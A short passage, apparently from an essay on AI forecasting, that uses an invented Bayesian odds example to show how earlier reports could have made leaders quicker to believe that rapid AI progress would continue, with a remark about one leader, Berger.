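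The reports may also have made leaders quicker to believe the evidence from new AI systems. For example, a leader who had read them might have put the chance that rapid progress would continue at one in five (odds of 1 to 4). If the progress of the next few years was four times as likely if that view was right as if it was wrong, the chance would rise to 50% (odds of 4 to 4). Without the reports, the same leader might have started at one in ten (odds of 1 to 9), and the same progress would have raised the chance to about 31% (odds of 4 to 9).

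In this invented example, the reader changes their mind only after seeing the progress, but ends up more convinced because of the reports. Berger didn't give such figures, but each year he still half expected progress to slow, so the reports had probably moved his starting odds only a little.
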